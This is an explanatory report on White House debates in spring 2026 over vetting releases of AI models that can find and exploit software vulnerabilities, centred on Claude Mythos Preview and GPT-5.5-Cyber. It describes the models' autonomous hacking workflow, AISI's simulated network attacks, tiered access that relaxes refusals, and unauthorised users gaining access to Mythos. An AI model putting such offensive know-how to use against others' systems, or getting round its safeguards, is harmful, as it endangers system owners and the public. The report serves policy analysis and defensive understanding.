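# White House deliberations on regulating releases of cyber-capable AI models in May 2026

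## Two restricted AI models and the federal rules in place in spring 2026

In May 2026 the White House debated whether the federal government should have a role in the release of AI models that can find and exploit flaws in software. Until then, American developers had decided for themselves when to release a model and to whom. Options ranged from early government access to a formal review before release. The White House called off the signing of a draft executive order scheduled for 21 May. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review for the most capable of these models.

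The debate centred on two restricted AI models, which their developers made available only to users they had approved. Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it to selected organisations. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opened GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security professionals on 7 May.

### What a cyber-capable model does

Large programs contain mistakes, and some of these, called vulnerabilities, allow an outsider to crash a machine, read private data or take control of the machine. Code that takes advantage of a vulnerability is called an exploit. A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find vulnerabilities, and in some cases exploit them, with little human help. Using ordinary programming tools, the model reads source code, picks out a possible flaw, writes an input to test it, runs the program and revises its guess based on the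 result. It repeats these steps, and when a test breaks the program, it can go on to write a working exploit.

Human researchers work in much the same way, but few have the skill, so many flaws have gone unnoticed for years. According to Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine. The maintainers had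 patched all of these by the time Anthropic described them.

Defenders and attackers need much of the same help from such a model. A maintainer needs to know that a flaw exists, and often needs a working exploit, because running it is the most direct way to check that a patch has fixed the flaw. An attacker can use the same exploit against someone else's server. But defenders must also write the patch, test it and install it on every machine that runs the software, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. This is the argument for a head start, in which defenders get the model before attackers do.

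### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to create such a head start with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. The eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to "over 40 additional organizations" that build or maintain critical software, bringing the total to more than fifty, though press reports usually put it at about 40. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

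Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. This complicates any rule about cyber-capable models, because a developer who improves a model's coding may also improve its hacking without intending to. Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped eventually to offer models of that class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. By October 2026 it had made some progress toward this by expanding its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply for access with fewer blocks, into three tiers and moving the Glasswing members into one of them.

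### GPT-5.5-Cyber

OpenAI instead released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April, with filters that refuse dangerous security requests. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* points out that such filters also hinder legitimate work, such as reproducing a known vulnerability in order to fix it. To address this, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme relaxes refusals for verified security professionals.

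OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use GPT-5.5 with looser filters for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. The most permissive level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure who needed to carry out authorised attacks on systems. It came with stronger identity checks and account controls.

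OpenAI illustrated the levels with a known flaw in React Server Components, a web software package. When asked for a working exploit, the default model refused and offered safer help, such as a version scanner. The same model under Trusted Access wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it, took over a test server and returned the server's system information. OpenAI said it would keep blocking members of the programme from stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting third parties' systems.

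GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mostly in refusing fewer requests. OpenAI wrote that the preview was "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks" and that it did not expect the model to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber evaluation. A source told the news site Axios that the model's abilities were roughly on par with those of Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*). The two statements are consistent because GPT-5.5 itself was already close to Mythos Preview.

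Anthropic kept its whole model from the public, while OpenAI had already put a model of similar ability into general use and restricted access only to the version with fewer refusals. A federal rule's drafters would have to decide whether it applied to a model's underlying ability or to what the model would do for an ordinary customer, because that choice would determine whether the rule covered GPT-5.5.

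### The British test and what came after it

Much of the public evidence on how the two models compared came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16 steps.

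On 30 April AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished it in 2 of 10 runs. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. A gap of one run in ten is too small to rank the models, and GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on separate expert-level tasks. The scores do support the weaker claim that a second company had a model in the same class within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, and this mattered more for policy than the ranking.

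The test was also easier than a real attack. The network had no active defenders, the models started with access to it, and they faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Some sceptics went further and accused Anthropic of exaggerating. They argued in part, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos as unique, but it gives little reason to think that either model was harmless.

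AISI's figures changed during May. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI, reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later saved version of the same model) finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The new checkpoint also solved a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had failed to complete. AISI concluded that a notable jump in ability does not always require a new model release. A single examination before launch, which the government was considering, could therefore miss later gains.

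These results were the evidence officials had that spring, and later models have far surpassed them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly in September 2026 with stronger protections against misuse, although OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates it the company's first model to reach "Critical" cyber capability. By OpenAI's definition, such a model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

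On 1 December AISI published results from a much harder network, "Zero Energy", which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, no security team was watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre noted, according to Infosecurity Magazine's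 *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

### The federal starting point

In spring 2026, no federal statute required developers to obtain approval before releasing an AI model. The closest thing to a federal oversight policy had been President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which asked developers to carry out safety evaluations and report on models with potential military applications. Trump revoked it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* contrasted that line with the White House's change of course fifteen months later.

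The Trump administration kept one part of the Biden arrangements, the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body founded after the 2023 order. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each agreement set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Staff would study how to measure the models' abilities and risks, and would suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements were voluntary, covered research, and gave the institute no power to hold a model back. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and on 5 May 2026 announced further testing agreements with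 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already in court against the government when it announced Mythos Preview. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told the company to remove its usage restrictions and accept a contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline at a meeting on 24 February 2026. It had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production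 Act, a law for compelling companies to supply the government, to obtain the model without restrictions.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. By early March, Hegseth had designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Such a designation lets the government keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems and out of contractors' work on those systems. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts.

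By April, a California judge had blocked the wider government ban, but the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation and set oral argument for 19 May, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The White House was deciding how to handle Mythos while the Pentagon was defending its blacklisting of Mythos's maker, Anthropic. Around the start of May, Axios reported, the White House was also drafting guidance to help agencies get around the designation and adopt new Anthropic models.

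The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She also found the designation under the first statute arbitrary. She noted that the government was then discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts", which was hard to reconcile with its claim that it feared sabotage.

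The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, upholding that designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that Anthropic might design its models to prevent uses the Pentagon considered authorised, and held that the law required no malicious motive. The judges said the definition turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The statutes' different wording explains only part of the courts' disagreement. The D.C. Circuit saw no causal link between Anthropic's speech and the designation, which the law firm analysis *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) describes as inconsistent with Lin's finding of retaliation.

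The September ruling stands for now. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse. The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

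In the meantime, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, though the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The designation is a purchasing measure and gives officials no control over which models Anthropic releases to other customers. It has still been costly. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The government could therefore hurt a developer that turned it down, even without a licensing law.

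### The agencies involved

Five federal bodies appear repeatedly in that spring's proposals, and none had general authority to stop a company from releasing a model.

- CAISI tests AI models for the Commerce Department, and can examine an unreleased one when the developer agrees to hand it over; by October 2026 it had a new name, CAISSI.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) advises the president on cybersecurity policy and coordinates the agencies that carry it out.
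- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, which gives it classified knowledge of how real attacks work.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to fix flaws in their systems, but mostly has to rely on advice when it deals with private operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.
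- The Treasury works with banks and financial regulators on the sector's cyber defences and can impose sanctions on foreign hackers.

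## The oversight proposals reported between late April and 6 May

### The objection to wider access to Mythos

In late April, White House officials told Anthropic that they opposed its plan to give more organisations access to Mythos Preview. The Wall Street Journal first reported this on 29 April. Anthropic had proposed adding about 70 companies, which would have brought the total to around 120, according to AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). An unnamed administration official confirmed the disagreement to Bloomberg that night, Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

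The Journal's sources gave two reasons, security and computing power. The security worry had some basis, because a small group of unauthorised users from a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Each new partner would add another place from which access could leak. On computing power, officials feared that Anthropic could not serve another 70 organisations without slowing the government's use of the model. The NSA was already using it. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* names David Sacks among those who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. Sacks had left his post as the White House's AI and crypto czar in March but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take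 time to arrive.

Officials raised the worry about computing power as customers rather than regulators, because they wanted to protect the government's own access to the product. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that in the same week the White House was holding "table reads" with companies to go over possible guidance for getting round the Pentagon's designation.

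Anthropic disputed the point about capacity. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that the company was in talks with the government about "bringing additional parties in". About a month later, on 2 June, it added approximately 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200. The expansion was twice as large as the one officials had opposed. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic credits several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, and requires each new organisation to meet its security standards before getting access. The announcement does not mention the April objection, so it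 is hard to know whether officials changed their minds, Anthropic changed its terms, or more computing power came online.

Press accounts differed on how strongly the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan. The Decoder wrote that it had "rejected" the plan, and The Next Web described Anthropic as "blocked". The official cited by Bloomberg said only that members of the administration had told the company they did not agree. None of these accounts mentions a legal order, but Anthropic seems to have waited anyway. It was in court against one part of the government and trying to win back business from the rest, which probably made an informal objection risky to ignore.

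### The New York Times report of 4 May

The following Monday, 4 May, Mickle, Barnes and Frenkel (2026) reported in the New York Times article *White House Considers Vetting A.I. Models Before They Are Released* that the administration was discussing an executive order on new AI models. They cited unnamed officials and people the administration had briefed. Shah (2026) noted in *White house considers vetting AI Models before they are released, NYT reports* that Reuters could not immediately verify the account.

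The order under discussion would have created a working group of technology executives and government officials to examine possible oversight procedures, but would not itself have imposed any. The options the group might consider included a formal government review of new models. White House officials had described some of the plans to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before, the same week as the objection over Mythos.

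People in the administration and the industry told the Times that a review might resemble one Britain was developing, in which several government bodies would ensure that models met certain safety standards. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* took the comparison to be with Britain's AISI. But AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did not determine whether either model could be released, and it published its GPT-5.5 results after the model's public release. A review like Britain's could therefore mean expert testing with no veto, or standards that a model must meet, which could delay its release.

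Some officials were pushing for a narrower system that would give the government first access to new models but would not block their release, according to the Times extract in Slashdot's *White House Considers Vetting AI Models Before They Are Released*. *Trump Eyes Federal Reviews for Advanced AI Models Before Launch* (Ticong, 2026) reports that officials had discussed roles for the NSA, ONCD and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies. CAISI was another candidate, although the administration had until then sidelined it.

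The motives the Times reported help explain why officials might want access without a veto. The White House wanted to avoid the political damage of a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack. It was also assessing whether new models had abilities that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could use. Later that week, Politico's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026) cited a US official who said that part of the aim was to let intelligence agencies study and exploit the tools before Russia and China knew of them. Early access alone would achieve most of that aim, but it would do less to prevent attacks. The agencies could start patching government systems, but if they found a model too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the developer not to release it.

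Tom's Hardware suggested that first access was functionally what the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic before their relationship collapsed. The comparison is loose, because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's two remaining restrictions, whereas first access concerns when the government sees a model. A developer could grant first access and still keep every restriction on use.

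On 5 May Politico reported a stronger proposal, a "vetting regime" floated by the White House under which AI companies would need government approval before releasing models, according to The Hill's *White House scrambles to tame AI fears* (2026). This form of licensing contradicts the account of officials who would not block a release, but both reports may have been accurate about different people. Mitchell (2026), in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, reported that the White House had worked on several draft orders and that some officials wanted to vet models aggressively while others preferred a light touch. Mitchell's sources also described a middle course, in which developers would have to submit models for review before deployment to win government contracts.

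### The ONCD plan for Pentagon testing

A separate proposal concerned the government's own use of AI. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported, also on 4 May, that ONCD was discussing a security framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI models before federal, state and local governments deployed them. The week before, ONCD had held two meetings on the security concerns raised by advanced models, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and one with their trade groups. Two people familiar with the matter told Axios that the framework was fairly far along, and one said work on it had begun before Mythos appeared. It was unclear whether ONCD would update the framework to account for Mythos and GPT-5.5.

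This plan would have let developers sell models to banks and the public at any time, with testing only when a public body wanted to use one. The Pentagon was an awkward choice of tester because of its dispute with Anthropic. Hegseth had just told Congress that "an ideological lunatic" ran the company, and his department would have led the tests on whether a city or a state health agency could safely use Anthropic's models. Axios did not report how the plan would bind state and local governments, which buy their own software.

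The table sets out the main proposals as their sources described them that week.

| Proposal | Who would decide | At what point | Could the government stop a release? | Would a restricted release count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working group | Executives and officials, who would only design the oversight | Before any review existed | No | Not stated |
| Formal review, perhaps on British lines | Unsettled; several agencies were candidates | Before public release | Unsettled | Not stated |
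| First access | The developer, after agencies had seen the model | Before public release | No | Apparently not |
| Approval before release | The government | Before release | Yes | Not stated |
| ONCD framework | The Pentagon would lead the testing | Before a public body used the model | No, it covered only government use | Yes, if the user was a public body |

The last column has the most gaps because no report said what counted as a release. Most referred to models reaching the public. Taken literally, that would have excluded Mythos Preview from the review for as long as Anthropic limited it to chosen partners, even if there were 120 of them. The review would therefore not have covered the only decision about a model that the White House had contested, a week earlier. It might not have covered GPT-5.5-Cyber either, and GPT-5.5 itself was already on the market.

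### The CAISI agreements of 5 May

While the White House debated what to require, the Commerce Department expanded the testing that developers already accepted. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before public release, test them again after deployment and do related research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were still in effect, and a spokesperson said they now reflected updated memorandums, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Five of the leading American developers therefore had such agreements.

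An evaluation starts when a developer gives CAISI access to a model, often a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators give the model tasks that bear on national security and record how far it gets. For a cyber-capable model, these would be like the tasks AISI uses, such as finding a flaw in a program or working through a simulated network. Evaluators need the version with fewer safeguards because the default model may refuse a task it is able to do, as OpenAI's React demonstration had shown, and they would then learn little about what a user who got past the filter could do.

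Experts on AI and national security from other agencies can take part in the evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can presumably use knowledge of real attacks that the government would not put into an open test. Evaluators then share their findings with the developer, which may change the product. NIST calls such changes "voluntary product improvements", and its announcement gives CAISI no power to delay a launch.

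CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST did not list the models or say how many evaluations took place before a launch. The number is good evidence that CAISI knew how to do the evaluations, but weaker evidence of whether they had ever changed a release.

Capacity was a more immediate problem. A brief from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, cited in Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, put CAISI's staff at about 30 and its funding since 2024 at $30 million. The institute called the centre "chronically underfunded", noted that similar centres in Canada and Singapore had received more, and asked Congress for $50–100 million a year. In 2025, the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for up to $155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up facilities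 such as high-security computing. Chris Fall had also just taken over as CAISI's director after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly forced out four days into the job. An order requiring CAISI to review new frontier models would have created a bottleneck unless it covered very few models or came with more money.

The announcement disappeared within a week. On 11 May Rozen reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department's link to it led to an error message and later redirected to CAISI's main site. According to a source in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026), officials had told CAISI staff to take the page down without explaining why. Another source described a tug-of-war over whether advanced testing belonged in the Commerce Department or with the national security agencies. That dispute may have led to the removal, but neither the White House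 nor the Commerce Department would comment on the record about the page. Nobody reported that the agreements themselves had ended.

### Hassett's comparison with drug approval

Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, was the first official to discuss an order openly. On 6 May he told Fox Business that the White House was "studying, possibly" an executive order to give developers a clear roadmap. He said future models that create vulnerabilities should go through a process so that they are "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". According to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), he also said it was "really quite likely" that any testing would extend to all AI companies, with Mythos as the first case.

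The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. The company must first test the drug, usually over years and in several stages of trials on people, and submit the results. Taken at face value, Hassett was describing a licensing system in which the developer would have to prove its model safe and the government could keep it off the market.

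The comparison fits AI models poorly in at least two ways. A drug keeps the same composition after approval, whereas a model can gain ability after its first test, as Mythos Preview did. It is also unclear what "proven safe" would mean for a model that helps both defenders and attackers. A regulator can weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects in the same group of patients. With a cyber-capable model, the users who benefit and the users who do harm are different people, and much depends on who gets access, which the restricted releases tried to control.

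Hassett may not have meant all of this. He said "studying, possibly", and left open whether testing would be mandatory. The White House did not immediately answer when Bloomberg asked. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, ran the response to Mythos, and was working with Anthropic to have the model "tested left and right" before any wide release, as Hassett put it in MeriTalk's *White House Weighs Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Models*. The best available hint about restricted releases is that Hassett expected a process to apply to Mythos first, although selected companies had been using it for a month. He seems to have thought it had not yet been released.

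The White House began to retreat that evening, when Susie Wiles, its chief of staff, wrote on X that Trump and the administration were "not in the business of picking winners and losers" on AI and cybersecurity, as Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) reported. Wiles added that the White House would empower innovators, "not bureaucracy". Her post did not mention Hassett or the FDA, and it did not rule out testing. A senior White House official was blunter on 7 May, telling Politico that Hassett's remarks had been "taken out of context a little bit". The official said that the White House wanted "partnership" with companies and that the people intent on regulation were "sort of the minority of the bunch".

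Sacks defended the retreat on Fox Business the following week. He said the real issue was Chinese and other models, which would have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months, so the country should harden its systems now. A review of American releases would not cover Chinese models, so this is a serious objection to relying on one, but it is a weak objection to giving American agencies early access, which would help officials learn which systems to harden. Hassett also backed away, telling CNBC that nobody was proposing "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs". Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, made the same point on 3 July, saying "There will not be an FDA for AI" (quoted in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*).

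During these days the White House gave a standard reply to the Times, Axios and The Daily Signal. An unnamed official said that any policy announcement would come directly from the president and that discussion of potential executive orders was "speculation". In the longer version that Mitchell printed, the same official said the White House was working with leading AI laboratories on "shared approaches and protocols" and weighing innovation against security. The official did not deny that an order was in preparation. Two days after the Times printed the reply, Hassett said on television that the White House was studying an executive order.

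Very few of the week's claims came from named sources. Hassett's remarks establish that an order was under study and that at least one senior adviser was considering approval before release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that there was "a very important calculus here between innovation and safety" and that the government would keep things safe, but he did not commit to a method. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence, told a Washington conference on 7 May that the government had to work out how to fix what needed fixing, because the models were "coming one way or the other". Politico interpreted this as an apparent endorsement of early assessment by the intelligence agencies. NIST's announcement documents the CAISI agreements.

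Unnamed people were the source for nearly everything else, including the working group, first access without a veto, the Pentagon's testing role and the reasons for opposing wider access to Mythos. The "speculation" reply and the claim that Hassett had been taken out of context also came from unnamed officials, so the corrections were no better sourced than the reports. Different news organisations agree that officials were considering some kind of early government access, and this is the safest conclusion about the plans. The evidence for a settled plan to license models is much weaker.

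### Could a president require vetting?

An executive order directs the executive branch. It can bind a private company only by using a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *The AI Executive Order*, its analysis of Biden's 2023 order. The FDA can keep a drug off the market because Congress gave it that power by statute. No equivalent statute existed for AI models.

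Much of what officials were discussing did not need a new law. A president can convene a working group and tell federal agencies to test software before they use it. CAISI can examine any model that a developer volunteers. As a buyer, the government could require review as a condition of its contracts, but a company could avoid the review by giving up the contracts. The legal difficulty begins with a rule that a developer must submit a model, and it becomes much greater if the developer must then wait for permission.

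An analysis in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, considered three statutes that might support a mandatory review. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict transactions in response to an emergency that originates largely abroad, and the Communications Act of 1934 contains wartime and emergency powers over communications. Lawfare quickly dismissed both because using them to subject American companies to a government review system would stretch the text further than courts would probably accept.

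The Defense Production Act is the more plausible candidate, and Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with it in February. Congress passed it during the Korean War to let presidents direct private industry for national defence, for example by making a manufacturer fill military orders before others. Biden's 2023 order had already used it to require AI companies to report on their training runs, their protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A separate Lawfare article on the Pentagon's threat observed that powers designed for steel mills and tank factories are an awkward fit for a dispute about AI safeguards, and that whether they apply depends on exactly what the government demands.

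Even Biden's use of the statute was contested. A Mercatus Center policy brief argues that the act's text and its definition of national defence are too narrow for some provisions of the 2023 order, and that earlier presidents had used it for tangible problems of supply and production. On that reading, a president could not use the act even to collect all the test results Biden asked for. Requiring companies to wait for government approval would in any case go much further than Biden's order, which only required them to tell the government about their models. The act was also due to lapse in September 2026 unless Congress extended it again. Lawfare concluded that the act was unlikely to provide a stable legal basis for vetting.

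Others have been more hopeful about existing law, though for more limited purposes. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists the Defense Production Act and export controls, which the government would turn to in June, among the promising ways to achieve some goals of an oversight regime. But the memorandum, too, says that a robust regime for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly require new legislation. So the disagreement is mostly about how much a president could do short of such a regime.

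A statute would not remove every obstacle either. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. It would still class an agency's restrictions on releasing an open model, or on offering access to a model over the internet, as a prior restraint. Prior restraints stop speech before it happens, and American courts are especially suspicious of them. The paper looks for lawful ways to constrain dangerous AI, so its warning does not come from opponents of regulation. It is far from certain that a court would treat a tool for breaking into servers as speech, but a developer fighting a licensing rule would have had a constitutional argument as well as a statutory one.

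Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI policy, took a similar view of the president's powers. In *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, a podcast published on 8 May, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to require vetting before deployment. But on 4 May, the day of the Times report, Ball and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser who also advises Anthropic, had published an opinion article asking Congress to require outside audits of developers' safety claims. As an interim measure, Ball and Kevin Frazier proposed a voluntary arrangement in which CAISI would "kick the tires" of new models. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, told Axios that the president could use executive action to set up a testing process while Congress worked on a law.

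The White House had influence even without authority, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had shown. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, warned in Axios that "regulating by contract" gives a huge amount of power to the agency that negotiates the contract, whose terms can become the administration's policy in practice. Tillipman was speaking of the Pentagon and Anthropic, but a rule that made review a condition of federal business would work the same way. Sources at the top AI companies told Axios that the companies were cooperating with the White House and saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps".

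## How OpenAI and Anthropic presented their restricted releases to the government

OpenAI and Anthropic had both been talking to federal officials for weeks when the press reported on 4 May that the White House might vet new models. Both companies said they were working out their restricted releases with the government. They disagreed publicly about how many defenders should have a cyber-capable model, and neither explained how much influence officials would have over which defenders were chosen.

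### OpenAI's briefings in April

In April, a week after releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber, the forerunner of GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI demonstrated it in Washington to about 50 federal cyber defence staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. Most oversaw day-to-day security tasks, and some came from national security agencies. OpenAI also briefed state governments and was starting to brief the other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

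The briefings were partly a way to sign up users. Officials who wanted the model had to apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber while the White House was still working out whether to examine the companies' models. A source told Axios that the officials went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

At the Washington event, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that the company's tiered releases would bring advanced tools to more organisations, such as local water utilities. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, hoped that government departments would help OpenAI decide which uses mattered most and would build channels for sharing threat intelligence.

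### The action plan of 29 April

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan with an introduction signed by Baker, repeats his two requests. It opens by rejecting limiting these models to "a very small number of approved partners". It does not name Anthropic, but Project Glasswing was the obvious example.

OpenAI argued that a few American developers would not keep these abilities to themselves for long, because techniques leak, competitors catch up and open-source models improve. Criminals also do not need the best models, since weaker ones already help them with phishing, scouting targets and writing malware. If attackers will have capable tools anyway, OpenAI reasoned, then keeping better ones from most defenders mainly hurts the defenders. It called its alternative "controlled acceleration". Trusted defenders would get the models quickly, with closer vetting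 and monitoring for more powerful or permissive models.

The weak point in this argument is the vetting, because a larger programme has more accounts for an attacker to steal and more insiders who might misuse their access. OpenAI answered that it could still act after release by blocking more requests, cutting a user's quota, demanding a fresh identity check or removing access. These measures work as long as customers reach the model through OpenAI's own service. They cannot undo an attack that has already happened or control a stolen copy of the model. OpenAI therefore devoted a chapter of the plan to protecting its models from theft, including by its own employees.

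OpenAI promised to give federal, state and local agencies routes into Trusted Access that suited their expertise. Within industry, it would give priority to companies that protect many others, such as cloud providers and security vendors, and would start with the financial sector among the key sectors. Allied democracies would gain access over time. OpenAI acknowledged that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities could not run such a model themselves, and intended to reach them through security contractors and programmes supported by CISA. This qualifies what Lehane had said about water utilities, since many of them would benefit only indirectly.

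In return, OpenAI wanted several things from the government:

- agreement on the main threats, including the risk that developers in hostile countries would soon match American models;
- faster intelligence about attackers, their methods and the ways they get round safeguards;
- advice on which federal missions, industries and software would gain most from the models;
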